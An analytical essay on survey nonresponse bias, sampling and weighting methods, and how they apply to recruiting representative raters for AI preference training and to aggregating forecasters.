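Survey organisers have long treated a high response rate as a sign of quality. Robert Groves challenged this in a 2006 review, and again in 2008 with Emilia Peytcheva. The 2008 analysis covered 959 estimates of bias from 59 studies in which respondents could be compared with the full sample. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), Groves and Peytcheva found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias.

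In *Science and survey management*, Tourangeau (2021) describes a reanalysis of the same data that partly restores the older view. The correlation between the response rate and the bias of a single estimate was −0.19, so response rates explained less than 4 percent of the variation in bias. When the reanalysis averaged the biases within each survey, the correlation was between −0.21 and −0.55, depending on how the surveys were weighted. A low response rate is therefore a warning about a survey as a whole but a poor guide to the bias in any one question, because the link between people's answers and their willingness to respond varies from question to question.

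Newer evidence is also mixed. In *Against All Odds*, Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025) examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 percentage points a decade, but bias did not grow. They measured bias using respondents from two-person households of heterosexual couples, half of whom should be women. This is easy to calculate across hundreds of surveys, but a sample can have the right share of women and still be skewed on opinions. Typical response rates in these surveys were also around 50 or 60 percent, far above the 15 percent in AI Impacts' survey. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 69 papers that found more bias at lower response rates.

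Extra recruiting effort can increase bias if it mainly persuades people who were already likely to answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of the 200 heavy chatbot users and 80 of the 800 others took part, and the result was 14 points too high. Suppose reminders bring in another 60 heavy users and 16 others. The response rate rises from 18 to 26 percent, but the error grows to 17 points. If all 76 new participants had been people who weren't heavy users, the error would have fallen to 8 points.

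Something similar happened in the 2009 Swedish Living Conditions Survey, where Lundquist and Särndal used a population register to check three traits of everyone in the sample. Tourangeau reports that bias on these traits was lowest after five to ten calls and then rose. A second round of calls raised the response rate from 60.4 to 67.4 percent but increased the bias on two of the three traits. If the interviewers had stopped calling each of eight groups once half its members had answered, they would have had a more balanced sample and made over a third fewer calls.

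### Reaching people who usually refuse

A new approach is more likely than another reminder to attract different people. Tourangeau describes an American telephone survey about crime in which Peytchev and colleagues called most people up to twenty times. Those who answered late gave much the same answers as those who answered early. The researchers then took a random subset of the remaining non-responders, cut the interview from 30 minutes to 14, sent $5 in advance and promised $20 more. Only 9.8 percent of this group took part, but the men who did reported being victims of fewer crimes on four of six measures. The women's answers differed less.

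Higher pay alone has worked less consistently. Offering $50 raised the response rate in AI Impacts' trial, but the trial was too small to show whether the answers differed. In a Gallup experiment, the response rate was 13.7 percent among households whose final letter included a paper questionnaire and an extra dollar, compared with 10.6 percent among those that got neither. Payment can also affect the answers. In an American postal survey, a prepaid $5 generally made the respondents more typical on questions about voting but made their answers less accurate.

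Some people can't take part in the usual format. Two German online panels became more accurate over the long term by including people who were offline; one gave them internet equipment and the other sent them questionnaires by post. Translation matters for AI ratings for the same reason, because a project run in English, such as PRISM, reaches only the English speakers in each country.

A trusted organisation, such as a church or a union, may persuade people to take part who would ignore a survey company, but its members may differ from everyone else. NORC's *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* gives the commercial example of a panel recruited through a travel rewards programme, which has too many frequent flyers. NORC has an interest in this criticism because it runs a competing panel based on random samples, but the point applies to any organisation that recruits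 through its own network. Recruiting through several unrelated organisations would reduce the risk.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

A probability-based panel recruits by inviting people from a random sample of addresses or telephone numbers. Many refuse, so the panel isn't a true random sample, but nobody can join uninvited. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three such panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks from government surveys and official records.

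| | Average error after weighting | Benchmarks with an error above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-based panels | 2.6 points | 11% |
| Opt-in samples | 5.8 points | 51% |

The size of the error depended heavily on the question. Opt-in and probability-based samples both came close to the 2020 presidential vote, but the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points. Some of that error may come from people giving false answers to collect the payment, rather than from who signs up. The probability-based panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who vote are more willing to join panels.

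The advantage may be smaller outside the United States. In *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, Vehovar and Čehovin (2026) compared one probability panel and one nonprobability panel in Slovenia with official surveys on 1,034 items. They measured relative bias, which is the error as a share of the true figure. For example, an estimate of 7 percent when the true figure is 5 percent has a relative bias of 40 percent.

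| Median relative bias | Probability-based | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 14% | 16% |
| United States (Pew's data) | 12% | 29% |

The two countries' probability-based panels did about equally well, so the contrast comes from the opt-in samples. Slovenia's result rests on a single opt-in panel, which may just be a good one. Its members also differed from the population in the same ways as the probability-based panel's members, but to a greater degree. For example, both groups were less happy and less trusting than respondents to the official surveys.

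Random recruitment also leaves plenty of error. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combined 44 studies from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23 percent, with much higher bias on sensitive questions. A company that hired its raters from such a panel would probably get closer to public opinion than one that used an ordinary opt-in pool, but it would still need to weight the results.

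### Why quotas are not enough

A quota sets how many people of each kind to recruit, such as 500 men and 500 women, so it resembles weighting done in advance. In the earlier example, where the women who volunteered averaged 48 instead of 40, weighting left the result 4 points too high. Recruiting 500 such women would reduce the noise but leave the same error, because they would still not be typical of women in general.

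Enns, Goranson and colleagues, of the polling firm Verasight, point out that Pew's opt-in samples already had quotas for age and gender combined, for race and ethnicity, and for education. The average error was still 5.8 points, and it was especially large for Hispanic adults and people under 30. One of the main attractions of opt-in panels is cheap access to small groups, but the people who fill a quota for a hard-to-reach group may be the least typical of it, since most of that group never joins a panel.

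For example, according to the National Research Council, Abraham and colleagues found that people who do volunteer work answer surveys more often than other people of the same age, sex and so on. A quota for young men would therefore include too many men who volunteer, and checking participants' ages and sexes wouldn't reveal this.

Recruiting a balanced sample can still reduce the bias that weighting leaves. In simulations with two Swedish surveys, Särndal and Lundquist found that weighting removed some of the bias, and that less remained when interviewers had first worked to balance the sample on the same traits. This approach involves pursuing reluctant people from a random sample, whereas a quota in an opt-in panel is filled by accepting the next volunteer.

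### Lotteries with quotas

Citizens' assemblies, which Ireland used before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, combine quotas with a lottery. Organisers typically invite a large random sample of residents and ask those interested for their age, sex, education and similar details. A computer then draws a panel that meets the quotas from these volunteers.

Many different panels usually satisfy them, so the organisers must decide how likely each one should be. One widely used aim is to make the lowest chance of selection as high as possible:

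$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{i}\ \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P$$

Here $\lambda_P$ is the probability of drawing panel *P*, and the sum is volunteer *i*'s total chance of getting a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) calls this objective Maximin. Leximin refines it by then raising the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on. Older methods filled the quotas one person at a time. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that they guaranteed volunteers no minimum chance.

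Suppose a panel of ten needs five women and five people under 40, and 70 of the 100 volunteers are men aged 40 or over. Maximin gives every volunteer at least a 6 percent chance of being selected.

| Group | Volunteers | Average seats under Maximin | Chance under Maximin | Chance if all valid panels are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 10 | 4.4 | 44% | 36% |
| Women 40 and over | 10 | 0.6 | 6% | 14% |
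| Men under 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 6% | 14% |
| Men 40 and over | 70 | 4.4 | 6% | 5% |

The panel meets both quotas but has almost no older women or younger men. Each older man on the panel requires a younger woman to balance him, so giving the many older men a fair chance fills the panel with those two groups. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* warns of this weakness in quotas for single traits. Reserving two or three seats for each combination of age and gender would fix it, but would lower each older man's chance of a seat to at most 4 percent. In September 2026, an EU-funded project urged the European Union to take such combinations into account in its assemblies (CORDIS, *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies*, 2026).

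The last column shows the alternative proposed in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), which is equivalent to drawing ten names at random repeatedly until they form a valid panel. It is easy to explain, and organisers choose only the quotas. Maximin and Leximin also give volunteers an incentive to lie, because falsely claiming a scarce combination of traits can greatly improve their odds of selection.

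None of these lotteries corrects for who volunteered. People with free weekends and a strong interest in the subject are more likely to volunteer, and the lottery can only choose among volunteers. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* uses traits such as age and education to estimate how likely each volunteer was to sign up, and gives people from groups that are less likely to volunteer a higher chance of being selected. This is propensity weighting done by lottery, so it also fails if the volunteers from those groups differ from the members who didn't volunteer.

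### Asking the public how AI should behave

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to recruit a representative group for training an AI model. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The survey company PureSpectrum matched the participants to the population by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic then used the results as a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge answers during training.

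The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable material. An algorithm sorted people into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that did. If 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller supported a statement, it would have 79 percent support overall but would score only 0.48, below the cut-off of 0.723.

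The smaller group could block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority too small to form its own group could not block one, and neither could people missing from the sample. The scoring also makes the exact proportions of the two groups less important, as long as the members of each are typical.

The most obvious gap in the sample was people unfamiliar with generative AI. The organisers screened them out because a trial without the screening had produced poor data. They justified this by noting that 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, but the other 42 percent may have had different views. PureSpectrum's system also didn't let the organisers balance the sample by race, which could matter for rules about discrimination.

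These absences probably made little difference for many statements, because opinion was one-sided. At the median level of disagreement, the vote was equivalent to a split of about 87.5 percent to 12.5 percent. Even if the screening excluded 42 percent of adults and all of them would have voted with the minority, the majority would still have had 51 percent. On more divisive statements, including the excluded adults could have changed which side had the majority.

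About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias.

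Unexpectedly, the model's answers to political questions were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, which fits the public's request for impartiality. People may want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, so how closely a model's answers match public opinion is a poor test of whether it does what the public wants.

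The experiment compared a model trained on rules from the public with one trained on rules from a company. It can't show what representative recruitment added, because it didn't include a third model trained on rules from an ordinary opt-in pool. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same existing human ratings, so any bias in that pool of raters remained.

Other projects have included more than one country, but even Community Alignment's five-country survey left out most of the world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for local assemblies that would feed into international talks. Choosing a global assembly by lottery would require translation and offline recruitment from the start, or the pool would consist largely of people who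 already use the internet in a major language.

### What to buy with a fixed budget

Suppose an organiser has $16,000 to spend on recruitment, and half of the target population are women. Recruiting a man costs $10 and recruiting a woman costs $40. Answers vary as much among men as among women, and the organiser weights the result.

| Men | Women | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 640 |
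| 533 | 267 | 711 |
| 320 | 320 | 640 |

Equal numbers are no better than the original skewed pool, because recruiting more women leaves much less money for men. The most precise split follows

$$\frac{n_s}{n_o}=\frac{W}{1-W}\sqrt{\frac{c_o}{c_s}}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of people from the scarce group and from everyone else, *W* is the scarce group's share of the population, and $c_s$ and $c_o$ are the costs per person. Women cost four times as much here, so the organiser should recruit half as many women as men. When the pool has fewer than that, extra recruitment beats weighting, and beyond it weighting is the better buy.

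This calculation covers only noise. If the women who join easily average 48 and all women average 40, every row of the table has the same 4-point error. Suppose a fifth of the women on a list answer the first invitation, and the rest would average 38 and cost $100 each to persuade. For the same $16,000, the organiser could recruit 600 men, 150 willing women and 40 reluctant ones, then weight the two groups of women by their true proportions. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20, the typical error falls from 4.1 points to 1.3, although the sample is smaller. In this example, following up with reluctant women is worth the money if the willing women differ from all women by more than about 2.2 points.

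The 40 women would have to be chosen at random from the reluctant, and nearly all of them would have to answer, whereas Peytchev and colleagues persuaded only about one in ten. Follow-up also requires a list of everyone invited. AI Impacts has one, but a company that hires raters from an opt-in panel usually has no list of the people who never joined, so it would have to start with a random sample.

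Slovenian data suggest that bias usually matters more than sample size. A probability-based online panel costs less than a traditional survey with its expensive follow-up, and Vehovar and Čehovin calculated whether the savings could buy enough extra participants to make up for the panel's lower accuracy. The savings were enough only when samples were small or answers varied a lot, such as in estimates for small subgroups.

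## Do these corrections work when models are trained on ratings?

Pollsters weight their samples to estimate one number accurately, such as the share of voters who back a candidate. Developers who train a model on ratings instead need it to handle prompts that nobody has rated. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that survey methods can help here too. Rating AI answers is much like filling in a web survey and is subject to the same selection bias. In their example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes is more likely both to agree to label possible violations and to see a violation where others see none.

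The researchers consider three remedies. Developers can recruit more varied raters, although many people have no interest in labelling data for AI models. Developers can train raters to give more similar ratings, which suits questions with a right answer but would erase the differences of opinion that preference data should record. Developers can also weight the ratings, but the researchers left it to future research to test whether weighting improves a trained model.

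### Copying the scarce raters' answers

A year later, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of weighting in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) copies the ratings of under-represented groups until the groups match the population. Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but each text has six ratings from A and three from B. The usual weights are 0.75 for an A rating and 1.5 for a B rating. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every B rating goes into the training data twice. Copying adds no information, and by Kish's formula the 12 ratings are worth 8 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 9 that people gave.

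The raters in the test were simulated. Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 real tweets and 12 people's judgments of whether each was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They invented two types of rater, one less likely and one more likely than the real raters to object to a tweet, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The table shows their four training sets and the results, at a difference of 30 points, for a tweet that half of the real raters found offensive.

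| Training set | Type A ratings (20% say "offensive") | Type B ratings (80% say "offensive") | Expected share saying "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Skewed, nine ratings | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| Skewed, twelve ratings | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on each set and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of real raters who had objected. For offensive language, the skewed sets produced larger errors, which grew as the difference between the two types increased. The adjusted set did about as well as the representative one.

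The models' yes-or-no classifications were about equally accurate whichever set they were trained on. This is unsurprising, since a tweet is still offensive by majority vote if the share of people who find it offensive falls from 80 to 70 percent. A filter that deletes tweets most people find offensive would gain little from PAIR. The correction matters more when a developer uses the probability, for example to send borderline tweets to a human moderator.

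PAIR did not help with hate speech, which raters had reported in only 16.7 percent of cases. For a wide range of differences between the two types, even the representative set gave larger errors than the skewed ones. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation, and the design probably explains much of it. For example, if 5 percent of real raters called a tweet hate speech and the difference is 20 points, simulated type B raters call it hate speech 25 percent of the time and type A raters never do, because a rate can't fall below zero. The share in the representative set is therefore 12.5 percent, while the share in the most skewed set is about 6 percent, which is closer to the 5 percent that the test treats as correct. When Eckman and colleagues looked only at tweets that had divided the real raters, where this problem disappears, PAIR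 seemed to help with hate speech too.

A simulation like this is the easiest case for weighting. Everyone of type B behaves alike, so the few who took part are typical of those who didn't, and the analyst knows each rater's type and the true size of each group. Copying is therefore guaranteed to correct the shares in the training data. The experiment shows that the correction also carries over to the trained model, at least in a small classifier.

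### A panel chosen by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to make the conversation ratings in PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries, represent American adults. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, uses the Leximin lottery that citizens' assemblies use. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The pool was so unlike the US population that the largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

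They used the lottery in two ways. For Hard Panel, they drew one panel of 145 people and trained a model only on the 5,737 pairs of answers that those people had compared. For Soft Panel, they kept all 57,750 pairs from all 1,394 raters and weighted each rater by the probability of being drawn. The Soft Panel loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \pi_i}\sum_i \pi_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\in i}\ell_j\right)$$

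Here $\pi_i$ is rater *i*'s probability of selection, $N_i$ is the number of pairs that rater compared, and $\ell_j$ is the model's loss on pair *j*. Dividing by $N_i$ keeps a rater with 100 comparisons from counting more than one with ten. A rater with a 50 percent chance of selection counts five times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Hard Panel's loss is the plain average of the same bracketed term over the 145 panel members.

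Sana and colleagues trained three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The models had no earlier training as chatbots. For comparison, the researchers also trained them on all of PRISM without weights, and on the subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

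As a yardstick they used the 75 principles that Americans had chosen in the Collective Constitutional AI project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Comparison | Share of contests won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel against unweighted PRISM | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
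| Hard Panel against unweighted PRISM | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's US subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

### Why did the smallest dataset do best?

Sana and colleagues conclude that it is better to make the raters representative from the start than to correct for their makeup afterwards. This is hard to accept given their proof that averaging Hard Panel's loss over every panel the lottery might draw gives exactly Soft Panel's loss. Both methods are therefore aimed at the same demographic mix, but Hard Panel discards 90 percent of the data. If representativeness were the whole explanation, Soft Panel should have done about as well as Hard Panel, or better because it had more data.

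The proof applies to the loss, not the finished models, so the models could still differ. Sana and colleagues also computed Soft Panel's weighted average separately within each small batch of pairs. This weakens the weighting, because a pair's weight then matters only relative to the others in its batch. But neither point is a reason to attribute Hard Panel's lead to its demographics.

One possible cause is luck. Only one panel was drawn, and its 145 members may have had tastes that happened to suit the constitution or the judge. The intervals in the table don't account for this, because they reflect variation in the questions and rankings but not in who was drawn or how a training run turned out.

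Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice, so training on the smaller datasets repeated each example many more times.

| Training data | Pairs | Approximate passes | Rivals beaten on average, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
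| Unweighted PRISM | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The ranking follows the number of passes at least as closely as it follows representativeness, and the order was the same for all three model sizes. These models had never been trained to chat, so training on the same good replies twenty times may have made their answers more fluent, regardless of who chose the replies.

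Sana and colleagues checked whether the smaller datasets had just changed the models more. They cut Hard Panel's training to 2,200 updates and the US subset's to 2,100, at which point the models' parameters had moved about as far as with the full data. The order stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over unweighted PRISM shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 rivals. This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the results, but it doesn't rule out repetition, because the training still passed through Hard Panel's data about 12 times and through the full datasets only twice.

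The unweighted model was also trained without dividing by $N_i$, so raters who contributed more data had more influence on it. Soft Panel's 2-point advantage could therefore come from giving every rater equal influence, from the demographic weights, or from both. The US subset also lacked this adjustment, which makes its comparison with Hard Panel harder to interpret. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters also changed the topics in the training data.

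The panel was an odd stand-in for the United States, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the American part of the study. Another 27 were in the British part, and most of the rest were elsewhere. A British Protestant can fill a quota for Protestants without having an American's opinions. Yet the panel did better than PRISM's own American subset on principles written by Americans, which is surprising if matching the American public was what helped. Sana and colleagues suggest that Leximin covers rare combinations of traits better and treats similar people equally, but this can't explain why Hard Panel did better than Soft Panel, which uses the same selection probabilities.

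Lastly, an AI model was the only judge. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, so it was consistent, but Americans might still disagree with it. Most of the constitution's principles also had broad support, so a model could score well by behaving better in general, without being closer to Americans on the questions that divide them.

The cheapest way to settle the matter would be to draw 20 panels by the quota lottery and 20 groups of 145 raters at random, then train one small model on each. Every model would get the same number of pairs, updates and passes, and every rater would count equally. If the random groups did as well as the quota panels, the gain came from the small dataset. If the standard deviation of win rates between panels were 4 points, 20 of each would usually be enough to detect a true difference of about 3.5 points. Training a model on the full data, with each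 rater counting equally but without demographic weights, would show what those weights add. A random sample of Americans should judge at least some of the answers.

Until someone does this, Soft Panel's 52 percent is the fairest estimate of what demographic weighting achieved, and even that may be too high. The advantage grew with model size, but each size was run only once and the largest model came from a different Llama release, so the trend could be chance.

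### How much is there to gain?

Other experiments suggest that the gain from demographic weights will usually be small. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on women's and men's ratings, the most extreme reweighting possible, and the toxicity of the replies differed by 3.5 points. If the effect is proportional, weighting a pool that is 80 percent male to an even split would change toxicity by about 1 point. In the same project, asking raters for a score on a five-point scale instead of a yes or no reduced toxicity by a further 4.4 points. Using only the replies on which all raters agreed cut toxicity by 4 points, compared with 24 points when every rating was used.

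Some tasks may need no correction. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a range of situations, with ten raters for each situation. The recorded demographic groups favoured each trait at similar rates, so weighting the ratings by those demographics would have added noise and changed little else.

PRISM may be a poor dataset for finding large effects. Its answers were too similar for the models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to learn traditional or secular values from them, and weighting the raters differently cannot change that. The data are also noisy. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, describes a reward model that learned from 1,113 PRISM raters but predicted the choices of 278 others correctly only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

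Fine-tuning a model for a particular country's culture doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of people there either. *Population Fidelity* compared models before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons by demographic group, the German version matched survey answers better than the original model in 42.5 percent and worse in 49.7 percent. Results for the Mexican version were similar. The study didn't test weighted ratings, but it gives reason not to assume that a model will represent the people its training was meant to represent.

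### Representative or reliable?

Some researchers weight raters by how reliable they seem instead of whom they represent. During training, *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of 227 raters is. This raised one Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. The improvement is larger than Soft Panel's, though on a different test.

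Population weights and reliability weights can conflict. If a method judges reliability by how well a rater's choices fit the pattern in everyone else's, a careful person from a small group with unusual views may look careless. Reliability weights would then count that person less, even though population weights would count them more. Reliability weights make sense when an answer is right or wrong, but for matters of taste they can give the majority more influence.

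Ignoring raters' reliability is also risky. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference, because people asked about something they have never considered will still give an answer. In PRISM and another dataset, they looked for raters who judged equivalent items inconsistently. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points out of 100. Removing people at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but they report that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction.

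Demographic weights don't correct for careless rating, and they can make it worse if a careless rater belongs to an underrepresented group and so counts several times. They also don't help when groups understand the question differently, which has to be fixed by asking a clearer question. If older raters take "helpful" to mean informative and younger ones take it to mean supportive, weighting balances the age groups but still combines answers to two different questions.

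The trait that matters may also be one that nobody recorded. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The pool they invited matched American adults on age, sex and ethnicity. But attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more of the errors. If people who like AI are keener to do this work, a pool can match the census and still approve too many mistakes. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task with six questions, few enough for any rating project to add.

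### Whose views should the weights match?

Every weighting formula needs a target population, which can't be chosen by statistical methods alone. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter mention in a footnote that it could be the people who use a model or the people it affects, but leave the discussion for later. In a conference keynote the following year, Eckman (2025) still listed the choice of population as an open question, along with how to use weights in training.

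The choice of target population can reverse a result. Suppose 60 percent of people under 35 prefer answer X to answer Y, but only 42 percent of older people do. If 70 percent of a chatbot's users are under 35, then 55 percent of users prefer X. If only 30 percent of all adults are under 35, then 47 percent of adults prefer X. Both figures are correct, so the developer must decide which group the chatbot should serve.

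Current users are a natural target population for matters of style, since nobody else has to read the replies, but a worse one when the answers affect other people. For example, companies that run websites buy hate-speech filters, but the filters affect the people who post and the people who are insulted. For rules about what a widely used model may do, all adults in a country, or in the world, are a better target. A company could also train or score models under several targets and publish the results. Where the results agree, it doesn't have to settle which target is right.

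Choosing a target population doesn't settle how much influence small groups should have. Coyne points out that a representative pool isn't the same as a diverse one. In a representative pool, a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population would supply one rater in a hundred. Some people think such a group should have more say, particularly on questions that concern it. Weighting its ratings more heavily can do this, but the result would no longer estimate what the population wants.

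Researchers often mix several target populations without saying so. Sana and colleagues, for example, set quotas for all American adults, filled them mostly with people from other countries' samples, and tested the result against principles from Americans who already knew about generative AI.

### What it costs in privacy

Weighting requires linking each person's ratings to their personal traits. Sana and colleagues used seven traits, including religion and marital status. With two categories for gender, four each for education and marital status, and five for each of the other four, there are 20,000 possible combinations for 1,394 raters. Most raters would be the only person with their combination, so anyone who knew those facts about them could find their ratings in a public dataset, even one without names. This risk is more serious for PRISM because some of its conversations are about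 values and controversial subjects.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite research in which crowdworkers protected themselves by giving false answers to demographic questions. A few false answers can make weighting much less effective. In the earlier example of 800 men who average 60 and 200 women who average 40, weighting brings the mean from 56 down to the correct 50. If just 40 of the men say they are women, the weighted mean is 51.7, and more than a quarter of the correction is lost.

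Publishing only the weights protects privacy less than it seems to, because a very large weight reveals that someone belongs to a scarce group. It is safer for the recruitment company to keep the trait data, calculate the weights and give them to the developer in a few broad bands. Raters also need a way to decline questions about their traits. Sana and colleagues set no quota for "prefer not to say", so people can refuse a question and still take part, but the panel might not match the population on that trait.

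*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no information about raters' personal traits. Ordinary RLHF can make a model almost always give the answer that a narrow majority of raters prefer. This method aims to make the model give each answer about as often as raters rank it first. It uses only the raters' comparisons to work out how large each group of like-minded raters could be, usually only within a range, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. The method suits harmless differences of taste better than safety, since few people would want a model to give a dangerous answer one time in ten because a tenth of raters liked it. It also reproduces the proportions of the rater pool, so it can't make up for people who never joined.

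A company could help correct for those people by showing the same pairs of replies to its raters and to a random sample, then weighting the raters by their choices on those pairs instead of by demographics. It would then hold a record of each rater's taste in chatbot replies, but not of their religion or ethnicity.

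## What corrects a crowd of forecasters?

Demographic weighting is a less obvious remedy for forecasters than for raters. It moves a crowd's forecast towards the population's average, which improves accuracy only if that average is closer to the truth.

Matching a crowd of forecasters to the census often doesn't correct its forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of forecasting skill, put questions about future events to 500 members of the public, recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements, and to 39 superforecasters. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the public's median forecast and 0.111 for the superforecasters',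 although the public supplied about 49 answers per question and the superforecasters only about eight. The superforecasters could also discuss the questions partway through, so their lead isn't entirely due to who they were. Still, matching the public sample more closely to the census probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

### Weighting by track record

Organisers can instead give more weight to people who have been right before. They first calculate each person's Brier score, *B*, on every question that has resolved. Some questions are easy for everyone, so they compare person *i*'s score on question *q* with everyone else's:

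$$z_{iq} = \frac{B_{iq}-\bar{B}_q}{\text{SD}_q}$$

A person's record is the average of these values, and the lower it is, the more weight *w* the person gets in the crowd forecast:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20, 30 and 60 percent. Their simple average is 37 percent, but if the third person has earned four times the weight of each of the others, the weighted average is 48 percent.

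*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction markets with polls in a geopolitical tournament where more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The organisers randomly assigned people to markets or to polls, in which they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers weighted people by past performance, gave older forecasts less influence and recalibrated the results to fit how often such events had happened. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to track records alone. The weights also reflected "behavioral patterns", as Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the study, told Penn Almanac.

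Short records mostly reflect luck. If skill varies between people with variance τ², and luck on a single question has variance σ², the share of a forecaster's lead that should persist after *Q* independent questions is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/Q}$$

If the standard deviation of luck on a single question is five times that of skill, 80 percent of a forecaster's lead after 100 questions should persist, but only 14 percent of a lead after four. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) accordingly recommends 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months. Few AI projects come close to meeting this standard. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's four AI outcomes may even reflect a single burst of progress, in which case a good record on all four is little more evidence of skill than one correct guess.

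When outcomes are years away, organisers can score people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank these scores second only to measured accuracy as a guide to skill, and subject expertise last. But this method assumes that the consensus is unbiased. If the panel as a whole underestimates AI, members who share that error will score well.

### Small elite crowds

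The most extreme form of weighting ignores almost all the forecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock compared markets, polls and elite crowds using 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015. The economist Robin Hanson summarises their results in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. A market with an automated trading mechanism, which Hanson invented, did about as well as polls with elaborate weighting, and both did better than their simpler versions. Selecting people helped more clearly. Using only the forecasters who had been in the most accurate 2 percent in one year improved accuracy in later years by roughly 14 to 18 percent, whether a market or a poll had identified them.

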